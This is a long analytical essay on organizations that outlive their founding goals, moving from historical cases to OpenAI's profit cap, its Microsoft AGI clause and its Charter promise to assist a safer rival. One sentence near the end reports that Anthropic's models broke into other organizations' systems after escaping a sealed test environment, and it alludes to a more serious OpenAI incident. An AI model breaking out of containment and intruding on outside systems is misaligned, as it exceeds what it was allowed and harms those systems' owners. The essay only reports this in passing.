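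Arthritis posed a different problem because another charity already worked on it. The Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation had proposed a merger, but its chapters voted the idea down and asked O'Connor to wait a year before entering the field. He refused, replying, "Individual diseases are not the personal property of individual organizations." The two charities competed until 1964, when O'Connor agreed to hand arthritis over to a strengthened rival, led by a doctor from his own staff. In 1965, after O'Connor's foundation had narrowed its work to birth defects, its contributions rose for the first time in a decade.

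The second mission has done a lot of good. Virginia Apgar, who had devised the standard score for a newborn's health, ran the foundation's research on birth defects and toured the country explaining them to parents. The foundation campaigned for vaccination against rubella, an infection that can cause deafness and blindness in babies whose mothers catch it during pregnancy, and helped set up intensive care units for newborns. In 1976 it took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. It now works for the health of mothers and babies, and its main concern since the mid-2000s has been premature birth.

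Someone judging by results for babies would probably call this a justified revision of the mission. The leaders had also replaced a disease that a vaccine could defeat with an area of medicine in which there will always be more to do, so no later president is likely to face O'Connor's problem.

### Two campaigns that closed

The American Anti-Slavery Society had the same argument ninety years earlier, but in public, and settled it by a vote. Congress had approved the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, in January 1865, though the states had not yet ratified it. At the society's annual meeting that May, its president, William Lloyd Garrison, proposed that it dissolve. Garrison had spent more than thirty years on the cause, and thought it absurd to keep an anti-slavery society going when slavery was dead. He thought members who wanted to help the freed people could do so alongside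 the many Americans who had never been abolitionists.

Wendell Phillips and Frederick Douglass opposed Garrison. Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, argued that slavery would not be over until Black men had the vote, because Southern states could otherwise rebuild it under another name. Both sides could cite the society's 1833 constitution, which named the abolition of slavery as an aim but also committed members to removing prejudice and winning equal civil rights for Black Americans. The members rejected Garrison's motion by 118 votes to 48. He stepped down, Phillips took over, and Garrison closed his own newspaper, *The Liberator*, at the end of the year.

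The society dissolved in 1870, after the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying men the vote because of race. Both sides had been willing to close it but had disagreed about which event should count as the end. Douglass had the stronger argument in 1865, because several Southern states soon passed laws that severely restricted freed people's work and movement. But the condition he set for closing proved too easy to reverse. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken the vote from most Black citizens despite the amendment, and the society no longer existed to oppose them. After slavery ended, a court also had to decide what to do with a bequest meant to help end it.

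The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded Freedom to Marry in 2003 to win marriage for same-sex couples throughout the United States. In June 2015, the Supreme Court ruled that they had that right in every state. Wolfson and his colleagues announced that the organization would close, spent some months recording how the campaign had worked so that other movements could learn from it, and shut down early in 2016.

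Freedom to Marry still had experienced staff, loyal donors and much goodwill, largely the same assets that had persuaded O'Connor to continue. Gay and transgender Americans also still faced discrimination at work and in housing. But other organizations were already working on those problems, and the campaign's staff and donors could move to them, so closing hurt the cause less than if Freedom to Marry had been the only group of its kind. Closing still carried some risk. In 2022, a Supreme Court justice suggested that the court reconsider the marriage ruling, and Congress passed a law to protect existing marriages. Wolfson's campaign had closed by then, so other groups had to do the lobbying.

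### When the reason for the work disappears

A goal that has become irrelevant can be harder to recognize than one that has been achieved, because nobody announces a victory. For example, many scientists, including refugees from Europe, joined the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944, Allied investigators learned from papers found in Strasbourg that the German effort was far behind, but the project continued. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists tested a bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

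Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, left at the end of 1944. He had persuaded himself that only a bomb could deter Hitler from using one, so he lost his reason for being there once Germany had no prospect of a bomb. He wrote in 1985 that he had also been shaken when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at a dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Few others left, and many who stayed told Rotblat they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few worried about their careers.

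The government created the Manhattan Project to build a bomb for use in the war, and officials had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943, so by that measure the project had not outlived its goal. Many scientists had joined because of Germany, but the organization had never formally adopted that reason. Still, the case shows how little a change in the original reason may matter once the work is nearly done. By the end of 1944, the project had enormous factories in Tennessee and Washington State and a weapon that might be ready within months. The people with authority to stop it wanted the weapon, and the scientists could decide only whether to stay.

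The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the military alliance of the United States, Canada and much of Western Europe, lost its main adversary in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. Its members kept the alliance and, that November, adopted a strategy that focused more on instability and ethnic conflict in Europe. NATO later intervened in the Yugoslav wars and admitted former Soviet bloc countries.

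NATO had much that was useful for other purposes, including a joint military command and long practice in planning together. Its 1949 treaty promised mutual defense against armed attack without naming the Soviet Union, so the governments did not have to amend its purpose. Skeptics could reasonably say that its members were looking for a new reason to keep it. Supporters could answer that the danger might return, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Finland and Sweden gave up their long-standing policies of military non-alignment to join. An observer in 1995 could not have known which side was right. Governments kept the alliance partly as insurance, and an organization can make the same argument about almost any danger it was founded to address.

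### How often do organizations die?

These cases are famous, and people tend to remember organizations that either lasted or marked their closing publicly. To find out what usually happens, political scientists have counted how many organizations survive. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies in one part of the American federal government in 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 agencies that existed in 1923, 148 (about 85%) still existed fifty years later. His method leaves out agencies that opened and closed between the two dates, including several that the government created to deal with the Depression and the Second World War. Such agencies were the most likely to have had a task with an end.

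International organizations cease to exist more often. Governments founded 561 of them between 1815 and 2005, counting only those with at least three member states and a permanent office, and 218 (39%) were gone by 2015. Half of those 218 ended within twenty years of their founding. Wars and other upheavals ended many of them. Organizations with a broad purpose tended to last longer than those with a narrow one, probably because they could move to other activities when one ended.

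An organization can also exist without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, looked at international economic organizations since 1950 and counted one as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress toward its stated mandate. About 52% were alive, about 10% were dead in practice, and nearly 38% were what Gray calls zombies, which keep their offices open and hold meetings but achieve little of what their members set them up to do. She attributes the difference to competition for capable staff. Organizations that can attract good people and let them make policy tend to stay alive.

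Some of the organizations Gray studied found new work. West African governments set up the regional body ECOWAS in 1975 to integrate their economies. It made little headway on trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and became known for its peacekeeping. ECOWAS had failed at its founding purpose, but few people in the region would have been better off if it had closed. Gray (2026) has since revised the scheme, which now sorts organizations into four states instead of three, and recommends judging an organization by what it does over time because people call organizations obsolete too readily.

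An organization's survival seems to have more to do with its size than its usefulness. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, by Debre and Dijkstra, studied 150 international organizations between 1815 and 2014 and found that the only significant predictor of an organization's death was the size of its secretariat, or permanent staff. Organizations with large staffs coped better with outside pressure. This fits Blau's theory, since a large staff has more people looking for the next task and more resources to pursue it.

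All these figures are weak evidence about what follows success, because hardly any of the organizations had finished what their founders asked of them. A federal agency that inspects meat, for example, has work that never ends, and most of the defunct international bodies closed because of a war or because they lost their funding or members. The studies show that organizations often survive without achieving their purpose, but not how often they survive after achieving it. The only evidence on that comes from individual cases.

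### What favors closing, changing or carrying on

| Organization | Who judged that the goal was reached | What it had left | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio foundation | Scientists running the vaccine trial, and then donors | Chapters, volunteers, researchers, a famous campaign | O'Connor and three colleagues | New diseases |
| Anti-Slavery Society | Its members, who disagreed | Speakers, a newspaper, committed members | The members, by vote | Five more years, then closure |
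| Manhattan Project | Nobody formally; Rotblat decided for himself | Factories, laboratories, a nearly finished bomb | Military and political leaders | A different enemy |
| NATO | Member governments, which denied that its work was over | A joint command and habits of cooperation | The same governments | Added tasks and members |
| Freedom to Marry | The Supreme Court, in effect | Staff, donors, campaign methods | Its founder and colleagues | Closure |

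For both of the organizations that closed, success was marked by a legal event that neither their leaders nor their staff could declare by themselves. That made it harder to keep changing the goal. But the polio foundation also had a clear and even more famous event, so such an event is not enough to make an organization close. Unlike the foundation, the campaigns had little reason to exist apart from their cause. Their supporters could move to other groups, whereas the foundation's volunteers were attached to the foundation itself.

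An organization is more likely to adopt a new goal when what it has built is useful for something else. The polio foundation's virus laboratories could work on other diseases, and NATO's command could run operations in the Balkans. An organization whose skills fit only one task is less likely to find a new goal. Banton and Sills give the example of the Townsend Organization, which campaigned for national pensions for the elderly during the Depression. It lost most of its members as prosperity returned and private pensions spread. It then offered recreation to its remaining members and sold goods to keep itself going.

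The Townsend Organization is an almost pure case of survival without purpose. Like Gray's zombies, it could raise just enough money to continue without having to achieve anything. Governments often keep paying modest dues to an idle international body because closing it would take more effort than ignoring it. Donors can be stricter. When the polio foundation's income declined, its leaders had to find a goal that the public understood, and the organization was better for it. With a large endowment, the foundation might have remained a vague "flexible force" for much longer.

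It also matters who decides. The Anti-Slavery Society's members had no salaries at stake in the vote, and its leaders argued in front of people who could overrule them. O'Connor's group was deciding whether to abolish its own jobs. None of the five organizations gave the decision to the people it was meant to help, although Douglass could at least speak about slavery from experience.

### How AI labs differ from these cases

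A lab that built AGI would be in nearly the opposite financial position from the polio foundation. The foundation lost income because donors believed it had finished its work, which gave the public a crude way to discipline it. A successful lab would have a more valuable product than before, and customers would pay for it whether or not they cared about the mission, so the lab would take in money fastest just when its original reason for raising it was gone.

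The lab would also have shareholders, including employees whose savings may depend on the shares. Wolfson could close a thriving campaign without destroying anyone's investment, but a lab's directors could not. Voluntary closure is therefore very unlikely. It would also be hard to debate the question as openly as the Anti-Slavery Society did, because each side's argument could move the share price.

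Closing an AI lab might be irresponsible anyway, because someone has to maintain its systems, correct their faults and prevent their theft. A vaccine, by contrast, keeps working after the charity that funded it closes. The nearest parallel is the Manhattan Project. The wartime organization ended, but Congress had moved its laboratories and factories to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the work in 1947. An AI lab could in principle hand over its systems in a similar way, if a competent body existed to receive them and the shareholders could be paid or overruled.

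Rotblat's example gives less reason to expect staff to slow a lab down. He left when Germany, the rival that had justified the work, no longer had a bomb program, and almost none of his colleagues followed. AI labs still have active rivals, so their employees have a stronger argument for staying than the physicists did. They would also find it harder to tell when their reason for joining had lapsed. The physicists' reason depended on whether Germany had a bomb program, but AGI has no agreed definition and OpenAI's mission has no clear end.

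For these reasons, closing or becoming a zombie is not the most likely future for a successful lab. The greater danger is that it prospers but is no longer guided by its purpose, which the survival studies would have trouble detecting. Such a company would meet often, hire talented people and produce a great deal. It would easily pass Gray's test of making some progress toward its mandate, because almost any popular product could count as progress toward benefiting humanity. OpenAI has already announced newer goals, but it is harder to establish whether they replaced the old promises or were added to them.

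## What became of the financial terms OpenAI wrote for the arrival of AGI?

OpenAI's financial promises are easier to trace than its promises about humanity because it wrote them into contracts, some of which a lawsuit later made public. In 2019 the company agreed to two terms with AGI in mind. One limited how much investors could earn if the company succeeded. The other, known as the AGI clause, excluded AGI from the licenses it sold to Microsoft. Both terms were gone by the end of April 2026.

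### The cap on investors' profits

OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing power, but it limited investors' returns. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. OpenAI said it wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff.

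Few startups return a hundred times what investors put in, so the cap would hardly have mattered if OpenAI had become an ordinary successful company. It was written in case AGI made OpenAI enormously rich.

The 100-fold figure applied only to the first round. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* explains that OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and by 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits". Microsoft's terms fit that description. It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026), and targeted a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The target comes from a planning document that emerged in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, who accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose. The judge dismissed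 his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the trial made many of the financial terms public.

The caps had therefore become tighter, as OpenAI had predicted in 2019, but under the 2023 terms they would also grow. GeekWire reported from the trial that Microsoft's $92 billion cap would increase by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in less than four years. OpenAI did not announce this change, and the public learned of it from the press.

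### Ordinary shares in place of the cap

In its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI dropped the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares with uncapped returns. The nonprofit gave up its right to everything above the caps in return for its 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant additional equity".

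In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), the board argued that a successful business would leave the nonprofit better funded. Fortune reported that the new agreement with Microsoft also lifted a restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise money.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose investors put in $1 billion in a single round and OpenAI pays out the same total over its lifetime under either set of terms. With a 100-fold cap, investors receive the first $100 billion and the nonprofit receives the rest, whereas with ordinary shares the nonprofit receives 26% of every dollar. The example counts employees as investors and ignores taxes, the warrant and any shares OpenAI issues later.

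The terms after 2023 were less generous to the nonprofit than a 100-fold cap on $1 billion would have been. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law who testified for Musk, said that OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion before the nonprofit received the remainder. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) puts the nonprofit's share of that $275 billion at $6.08 billion. The table assumes that OpenAI would have paid all claims on the $275 billion in proportion to their size. It also shows what would happen if OpenAI paid nothing for ten years while every claim grew by 20% a year.

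| Terms | Investors' share of $50 billion | Nonprofit's share of $50 billion | Investors' share of $1 trillion | Nonprofit's share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold cap on $1 billion | $50 billion | Nothing | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| 2023 terms, with $275 billion owed first | $49 billion | $1 billion | $269 billion | $731 billion |
| 2023 terms after ten years of increases | $49 billion | $1 billion | $978 billion | $22 billion |
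| Ordinary shares, with 26% for the nonprofit | $37 billion | $13 billion | $740 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit's shares and the simple cap break even at a total payout of about $135 billion, where the total minus $100 billion equals 26% of the total. The nonprofit does far better with shares if the payout is $50 billion, but at $1 trillion it would have received more than three times as much under the simple cap. Under the 2023 terms, before any increases, the break-even point is about $363 billion.

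OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, well past both figures, but that doesn't show that the nonprofit made a bad exchange. A valuation is an estimate of future profits, and investors agreed to this one for uncapped shares. They would probably have invested less under the old terms, and each new investor would have added to what OpenAI owed before the nonprofit received the remainder.

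The annual increases also make the old terms look less valuable. After ten years, the $275 billion would have grown to about $1.7 trillion, and the nonprofit would have been better off under the old terms only if OpenAI paid out more than roughly $2.25 trillion. OpenAI had therefore weakened the cap in 2023, two years before removing it.

Even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, accepts that the nonprofit gained something, since its stake is now worth close to $200 billion and it can start spending sooner. The campaign objects to losing the caps because they limited investors' influence in a future where OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. A foundation that mainly wanted to fund medical research this decade might sensibly prefer the shares. But OpenAI's nonprofit exists to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, so it had more reason to care about the trillion-dollar outcomes,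 where it gave up the most.

### Keeping AGI out of Microsoft's license

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). Microsoft would have the right to use systems OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself. The companies took their definition of AGI from the OpenAI Charter, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a repost of a news item about the 36-page contract, which became public at the trial.

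The nonprofit's board had the final say on whether AGI had arrived. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's website: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." If the board declared it, OpenAI could keep its most valuable system or sell it elsewhere, and Microsoft would be left with the older ones. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration at the expense of Microsoft, which had no vote. The board would still have had reason to hesitate, because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers.

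Heise's *General artificial intelligence* reports that the clause was meant to stop Microsoft from misusing AGI. The clause also gave OpenAI a strong position in any later negotiation.

The Charter's definition was too loose for a contract worth billions of dollars, and in 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on something more concrete. OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the Charter's test. The wording Willison quotes refers to the ability to make the $100 billion, though some reports, including Heise's, say that OpenAI had to make it first. That ability would have to be forecast, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had it.

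The board kept its power to declare AGI, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains, but it would now have to defend a declaration with financial projections. Microsoft's $92 billion was probably most of the $100 billion. If so, Microsoft would lose access to new technology only when its return looked fairly safe. The clause was originally meant to keep AGI from a commercial partner, but after 2023 it also protected that partner's investment. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a declaration on these terms seemed a long way off, which suited Microsoft.

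Reports conflict about what else Microsoft got in 2023. Luciano-Adams writes that the agreement already gave it access to AGI, and The Decoder cites a source who said it would have OpenAI's technology until 2030 with or without AGI. Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered the same day of testimony as Luciano-Adams, dates Microsoft's rights after AGI to the 2025 restructuring. The later date is more likely because OpenAI presented those rights as new when it announced them in October 2025.

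### What Microsoft won in 2025

By mid-2025, OpenAI's executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to a news report summarized by OODA Loop. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and in June The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was withholding it to get the AGI clause removed. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter later acknowledged in court that the company had effective approval rights over OpenAI's major transactions, but said it had never rejected a request, GeekWire reported.

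Microsoft got most of what it wanted. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's license to its models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. TechRadar noted that nobody had explained who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or how they would decide.

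If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. That access would otherwise last through 2030. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to argue for delay. But Microsoft would keep its most important right, the use of AGI, whatever the panel decided. It could also now pursue AGI on its own or with other partners.

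OpenAI became free to develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Nolan (2025) concluded in *Fortune* that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership and gained a large block of shares.

### The end of the AGI clause

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that Amazon, one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing, would invest up to $50 billion. The same day, *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2026) said that the two companies' own agreement still stood and that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". OpenAI could therefore still declare AGI, subject to the panel, and each company had the same reasons as before to want that declaration early or late.

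The Amazon deal may have created a new reason to declare AGI. Amazon would pay $35 billion of its investment only when certain conditions were met. While the terms were still being negotiated, The Standard carried a report that this money could depend on an AGI milestone or a public share offering. According to GeekWire, Amazon's filings confirm that an offering would trigger the payment, but the other milestone is redacted. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the milestone was something other than AGI. His remark doesn't rule out an AGI milestone, because a payment triggered by AGI wouldn't end the deal.

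Two months later, on April 27, the companies removed what was left of Microsoft's AGI clause. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) said it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, but the total was now capped, reportedly at $38 billion. Microsoft kept its license through 2032, though the license was no longer exclusive, and it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models.

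The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Since April, the partnership has not required anyone to decide whether OpenAI has AGI, and neither company gains anything under it by declaring or denying that OpenAI does. When OpenAI's leaders spoke of AGI's arrival that September, their statements did not change what Microsoft could use or what OpenAI owed it.

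### Were these bad contract terms or protections that OpenAI gave up?

AGI was arguably a poor trigger for a commercial contract. Nadella doubted that it could be reached at all, his partners at OpenAI thought they were nearly there, and billions of dollars depended on who was right. The clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to exaggerate its progress. With fixed dates, both companies can plan, and OpenAI can discuss AGI without Microsoft checking each sentence for a legal claim. The April 2026 agreement fits this explanation fairly well. To settle an argument about Amazon, OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by declaring AGI, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive license.

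The timing of the earlier changes suggests a less innocent explanation. OpenAI kept AGI out of Microsoft's license for six years, then agreed to include it a few months after its executives reportedly thought a declaration was close. It also chose to let the license run through 2032. Altman has said he expects to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so on his forecast the license would cover several years of AGI. A fixed end date could have protected the mission just as effectively as an AGI clause, but only if the license ended before AGI arrived.

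OpenAI removed the profit cap because investors wanted higher returns and it wanted their capital, which is the usual cause of mission drift. The vagueness of "AGI" can't explain the removal, because the cap was a sum of money that OpenAI could have applied without anyone agreeing on what AGI meant. Removing it may still have been the right decision, since a lab that runs out of money can do little to ensure that anyone benefits from AGI. OpenAI had also left itself room to change the arrangement. It said in 2019 that it hoped the structure would work "until our mission is complete" but that it might revise the details as the world changed.

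The decision to drop the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's license is harder to explain by poor drafting. In October 2025 the companies created a panel to decide whether AGI had arrived, so they had at least the beginnings of a clearer test. They could have ended Microsoft's access when the panel confirmed AGI. Instead they used the panel for the terms on revenue and research methods, and gave Microsoft the AGI models regardless of its decision. Still, the original clause may not have protected the public much, because it kept AGI from Microsoft but left OpenAI free to sell it to any other company.

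Records of the 2025 negotiations would help show which explanation is better. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. If those advisers valued the profits above the caps and the power to withhold AGI, and the directors bargained for a fair price, then the nonprofit made a considered exchange. If the directors mostly discussed the two rights as obstacles to raising money, it looks much more as though they gave up protections to make fundraising easier. OpenAI's internal forecasts from that year matter too, because the power to withhold AGI is worth far more to a board that expects AGI in 2027 than to one that expects it in 2050.

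If the contract's "safety guardrails" set real limits on what Microsoft can do with a model more capable than its own staff, part of the original protection has survived in a more precise form. The companies have not published the guardrails, though they have published dates for the license and the payments.

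## Does OpenAI still promise to stop competing and help a safer rival?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It would work out the details case by case, but one example of a trigger was a rival having "a better-than-even chance" of succeeding within two years. OpenAI made this promise, its most unusual one about AGI, to the public. No other company signed it, unlike the financial terms OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake.

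The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, and OpenAI has not announced that it is withdrawing it. But the company has not explained how it would carry out the promise, and a newer statement of its principles leaves the promise out.

### The race OpenAI wanted to avoid

In its Charter, OpenAI justified the promise by warning that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for "adequate safety precautions". Suppose two labs are two months apart, and both would like to spend six months testing their best system before they build a stronger one. The leader would lose its lead by testing alone, and the follower would fall further behind, so each has a reason to keep building even though both might prefer that everyone wait. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), calls this a race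 to the bottom and quotes the Charter to show that OpenAI recognized the danger.

OpenAI's solution was to drop out and help the leader. That would give the leader more time, but only as much as its lead over the next competitor. If OpenAI were two months behind the leader and another lab four months behind, OpenAI's withdrawal would increase the lead from two months to four, plus any time gained from OpenAI's help. The promise would do the most good if there were only two serious projects, but by 2026 there were more. It also does nothing when OpenAI is ahead. OpenAI would have the same reason to hurry if a careful rival were just behind it, but it did not promise to slow down in that position.

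The promise fits OpenAI's mission, which is about who benefits from AGI, not who builds it. Not For Private Gain quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

By September 2026 the labs were in much the kind of race OpenAI had feared. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow down on their own and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "the idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Eight years earlier, OpenAI had described a form of restraint it could begin without a government if a suitable rival was close enough.

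### When the promise would apply

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". Presumably the rival would have to share the Charter's aims, such as spreading the benefits of AGI widely. The term could be read strictly enough to exclude every company with shareholders, or loosely enough to include any company with a decent mission statement. "Safety-conscious" is a fairly low bar. The rival does not have to be safer than OpenAI, so OpenAI could not use its own better precautions as an excuse.

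The timing is less clear, because "comes close to building AGI before we do" has two readings. It could mean that the rival gets close while OpenAI is not yet close, in which case the promise would not apply if OpenAI were also close. Or it could mean only that the rival is likely to build AGI first, which would cover the close race that OpenAI said it feared.

"Success" is also ambiguous. If it means building AGI at all, several labs can each have a better-than-even chance at once. For example, OpenAI might have a 60% chance of building it within two years and a rival 55%. If it means building AGI first, at most one lab can be above 50%. In a tight race among three or four labs, probably none would be, so the sample trigger would not be met when the race was closest.

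OpenAI named nobody to make these judgments, so they presumably fall to its directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, notes that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Most of the people deciding whether a competitor deserved help would therefore also have duties to investors who stood to lose from that help. They would also need to know how far the competitor had progressed, and labs keep much of that secret.

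### Assistance and antitrust law

Some ways of helping a rival would demand far more of OpenAI than others. Felstead's list includes joint safety testing, reports of accidents and near misses, the exchange of safety methods and shared computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have already done some of this while continuing to compete. They ran a trial alignment-testing exercise together in 2025, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have a voluntary information-sharing arrangement.

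Computing power and experienced researchers would help a rival more, but they could also speed up its work. A lab that used OpenAI's data centers to train a larger model sooner would have less time for precautions. An agreement would therefore have to specify how the rival could use the help, and OpenAI's Charter does not cover this.

The main legal obstacle is antitrust law. In general, a company may choose on its own to leave a market, but competitors may not agree that one of them will leave. OpenAI could announce by itself that it was stopping, but the case-by-case agreement it planned to make with the rival would be riskier. The legal concerns Felstead identifies include agreements to restrict output, divide up a market and share competitively sensitive information. A stop-and-assist agreement could involve all three.

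Until 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines accepting that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may discourage labs from cooperating, even if their fears are unfounded, and suggests new legislation or guidance modeled on existing rules for joint research.

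Antitrust law gives OpenAI a better excuse for delaying than for doing nothing. OpenAI's promise made no exception for antitrust, and the company could stop competing or publish its safety research without anyone's agreement. The Justice Department also has a procedure for telling companies whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, so OpenAI could draft an agreement and ask about it well before it needed one.

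### Had the condition arrived by March 2026?

In March 2026, critics argued that the Charter already required OpenAI to stop competing. They were right only if the promise was in force, AGI was likely within about two years, and a value-aligned, safety-conscious rival was close to building it.

The critics had good evidence that the promise itself still stood. The Charter was on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI had reaffirmed it to two state attorneys general five months earlier.

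OpenAI's leaders supplied much of the evidence that AGI was near. The critics could point to the executives' reported belief in mid-2025 that they would soon declare AGI. Altman later forecast an internal AGI by the end of 2026, in an August interview with *Time* that Not For Private Gain cites. These forecasts come from people with reasons to be optimistic, but OpenAI can hardly describe AGI as near in public and then treat it as remote when interpreting its Charter.

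The obvious candidate for the rival was Anthropic. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that Anthropic's valuation reached $800 billion in April, on a par with OpenAI's. Valuation is at best indirect evidence of technical progress, because investors also pay for expected sales. If the two companies were level, it is also doubtful that Anthropic had come close to AGI "before" OpenAI. Leads can also be short. By September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was calling the new GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026).

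As for values, Anthropic had refused in February to give the US government unrestricted access to its AI for military use. The government labeled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed a military contract. Giving up business is better evidence of a company's values than a mission statement. But the dispute was about how customers may use AI, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic could control what it built. Anthropic's models later broke into other organizations' systems after a testing error left the models outside a sealed environment, though according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's own incident that summer was more serious.

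OpenAI could also have replied that its withdrawal would not end the race, since Google and others would have carried on and Anthropic would still have had to hurry. This is a reasonable doubt about whether the promise was wise, but OpenAI made it without an exception for when other competitors stay in the race.

The argument shows that OpenAI had good reason to consider the question in early 2026 and tell the public what it concluded. But even if every premise is true, OpenAI didn't necessarily break a definite rule, because it offered the two-year trigger only as an example of what a condition "might be".

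### What if AGI arrived in September 2026?

OpenAI's leaders spoke of AGI's arrival in September 2026. If they were right, the sample trigger's two-year window began in September 2024. Only someone with perfect foresight would have put the chance of success at 100% then, so it is fairer to judge OpenAI by what its leaders believed at the time.

In late 2024, an honest estimate of any single rival's chance of building AGI soon might well have been below 50%. OpenAI did not yet have to stop competing, but it had reason to start tracking such estimates. By mid-2025, its executives reportedly thought they were close to declaring AGI, and it would have been odd to believe that competitors with similar models were still far from it. From then on, OpenAI should have had a dated forecast for each serious rival, a view on which rivals were safety-conscious, and a draft agreement that antitrust lawyers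 had read. If the negotiations and legal review took a year, OpenAI had to begin by September 2025 to have an agreement in place when AGI arrived.

OpenAI's obligations after that depend on who was ahead. If a safety-conscious rival was clearly ahead, OpenAI should have stopped competing, probably during 2025. If the two were roughly level, the Charter's wording doesn't settle the matter, though talks about slowing down together would have served its purpose. If OpenAI was ahead, as Friar's description of Astra implies it was by the end, it had no obligation to help anyone and could have raced to AGI with a careful rival close behind without breaking its promise.

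OpenAI's Charter also has no rule for when to start competing again after a false alarm. If OpenAI had stopped in 2025 and the rival's progress had then stalled, many of OpenAI's researchers might have left before it restarted. Keeping the promise would mean giving up so much, and would be so hard to reverse, that directors have a strong incentive to decide it isn't yet time to stop.

OpenAI may have made some of these preparations in private. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking the company to describe what it had done.

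### The case for adaptable principles

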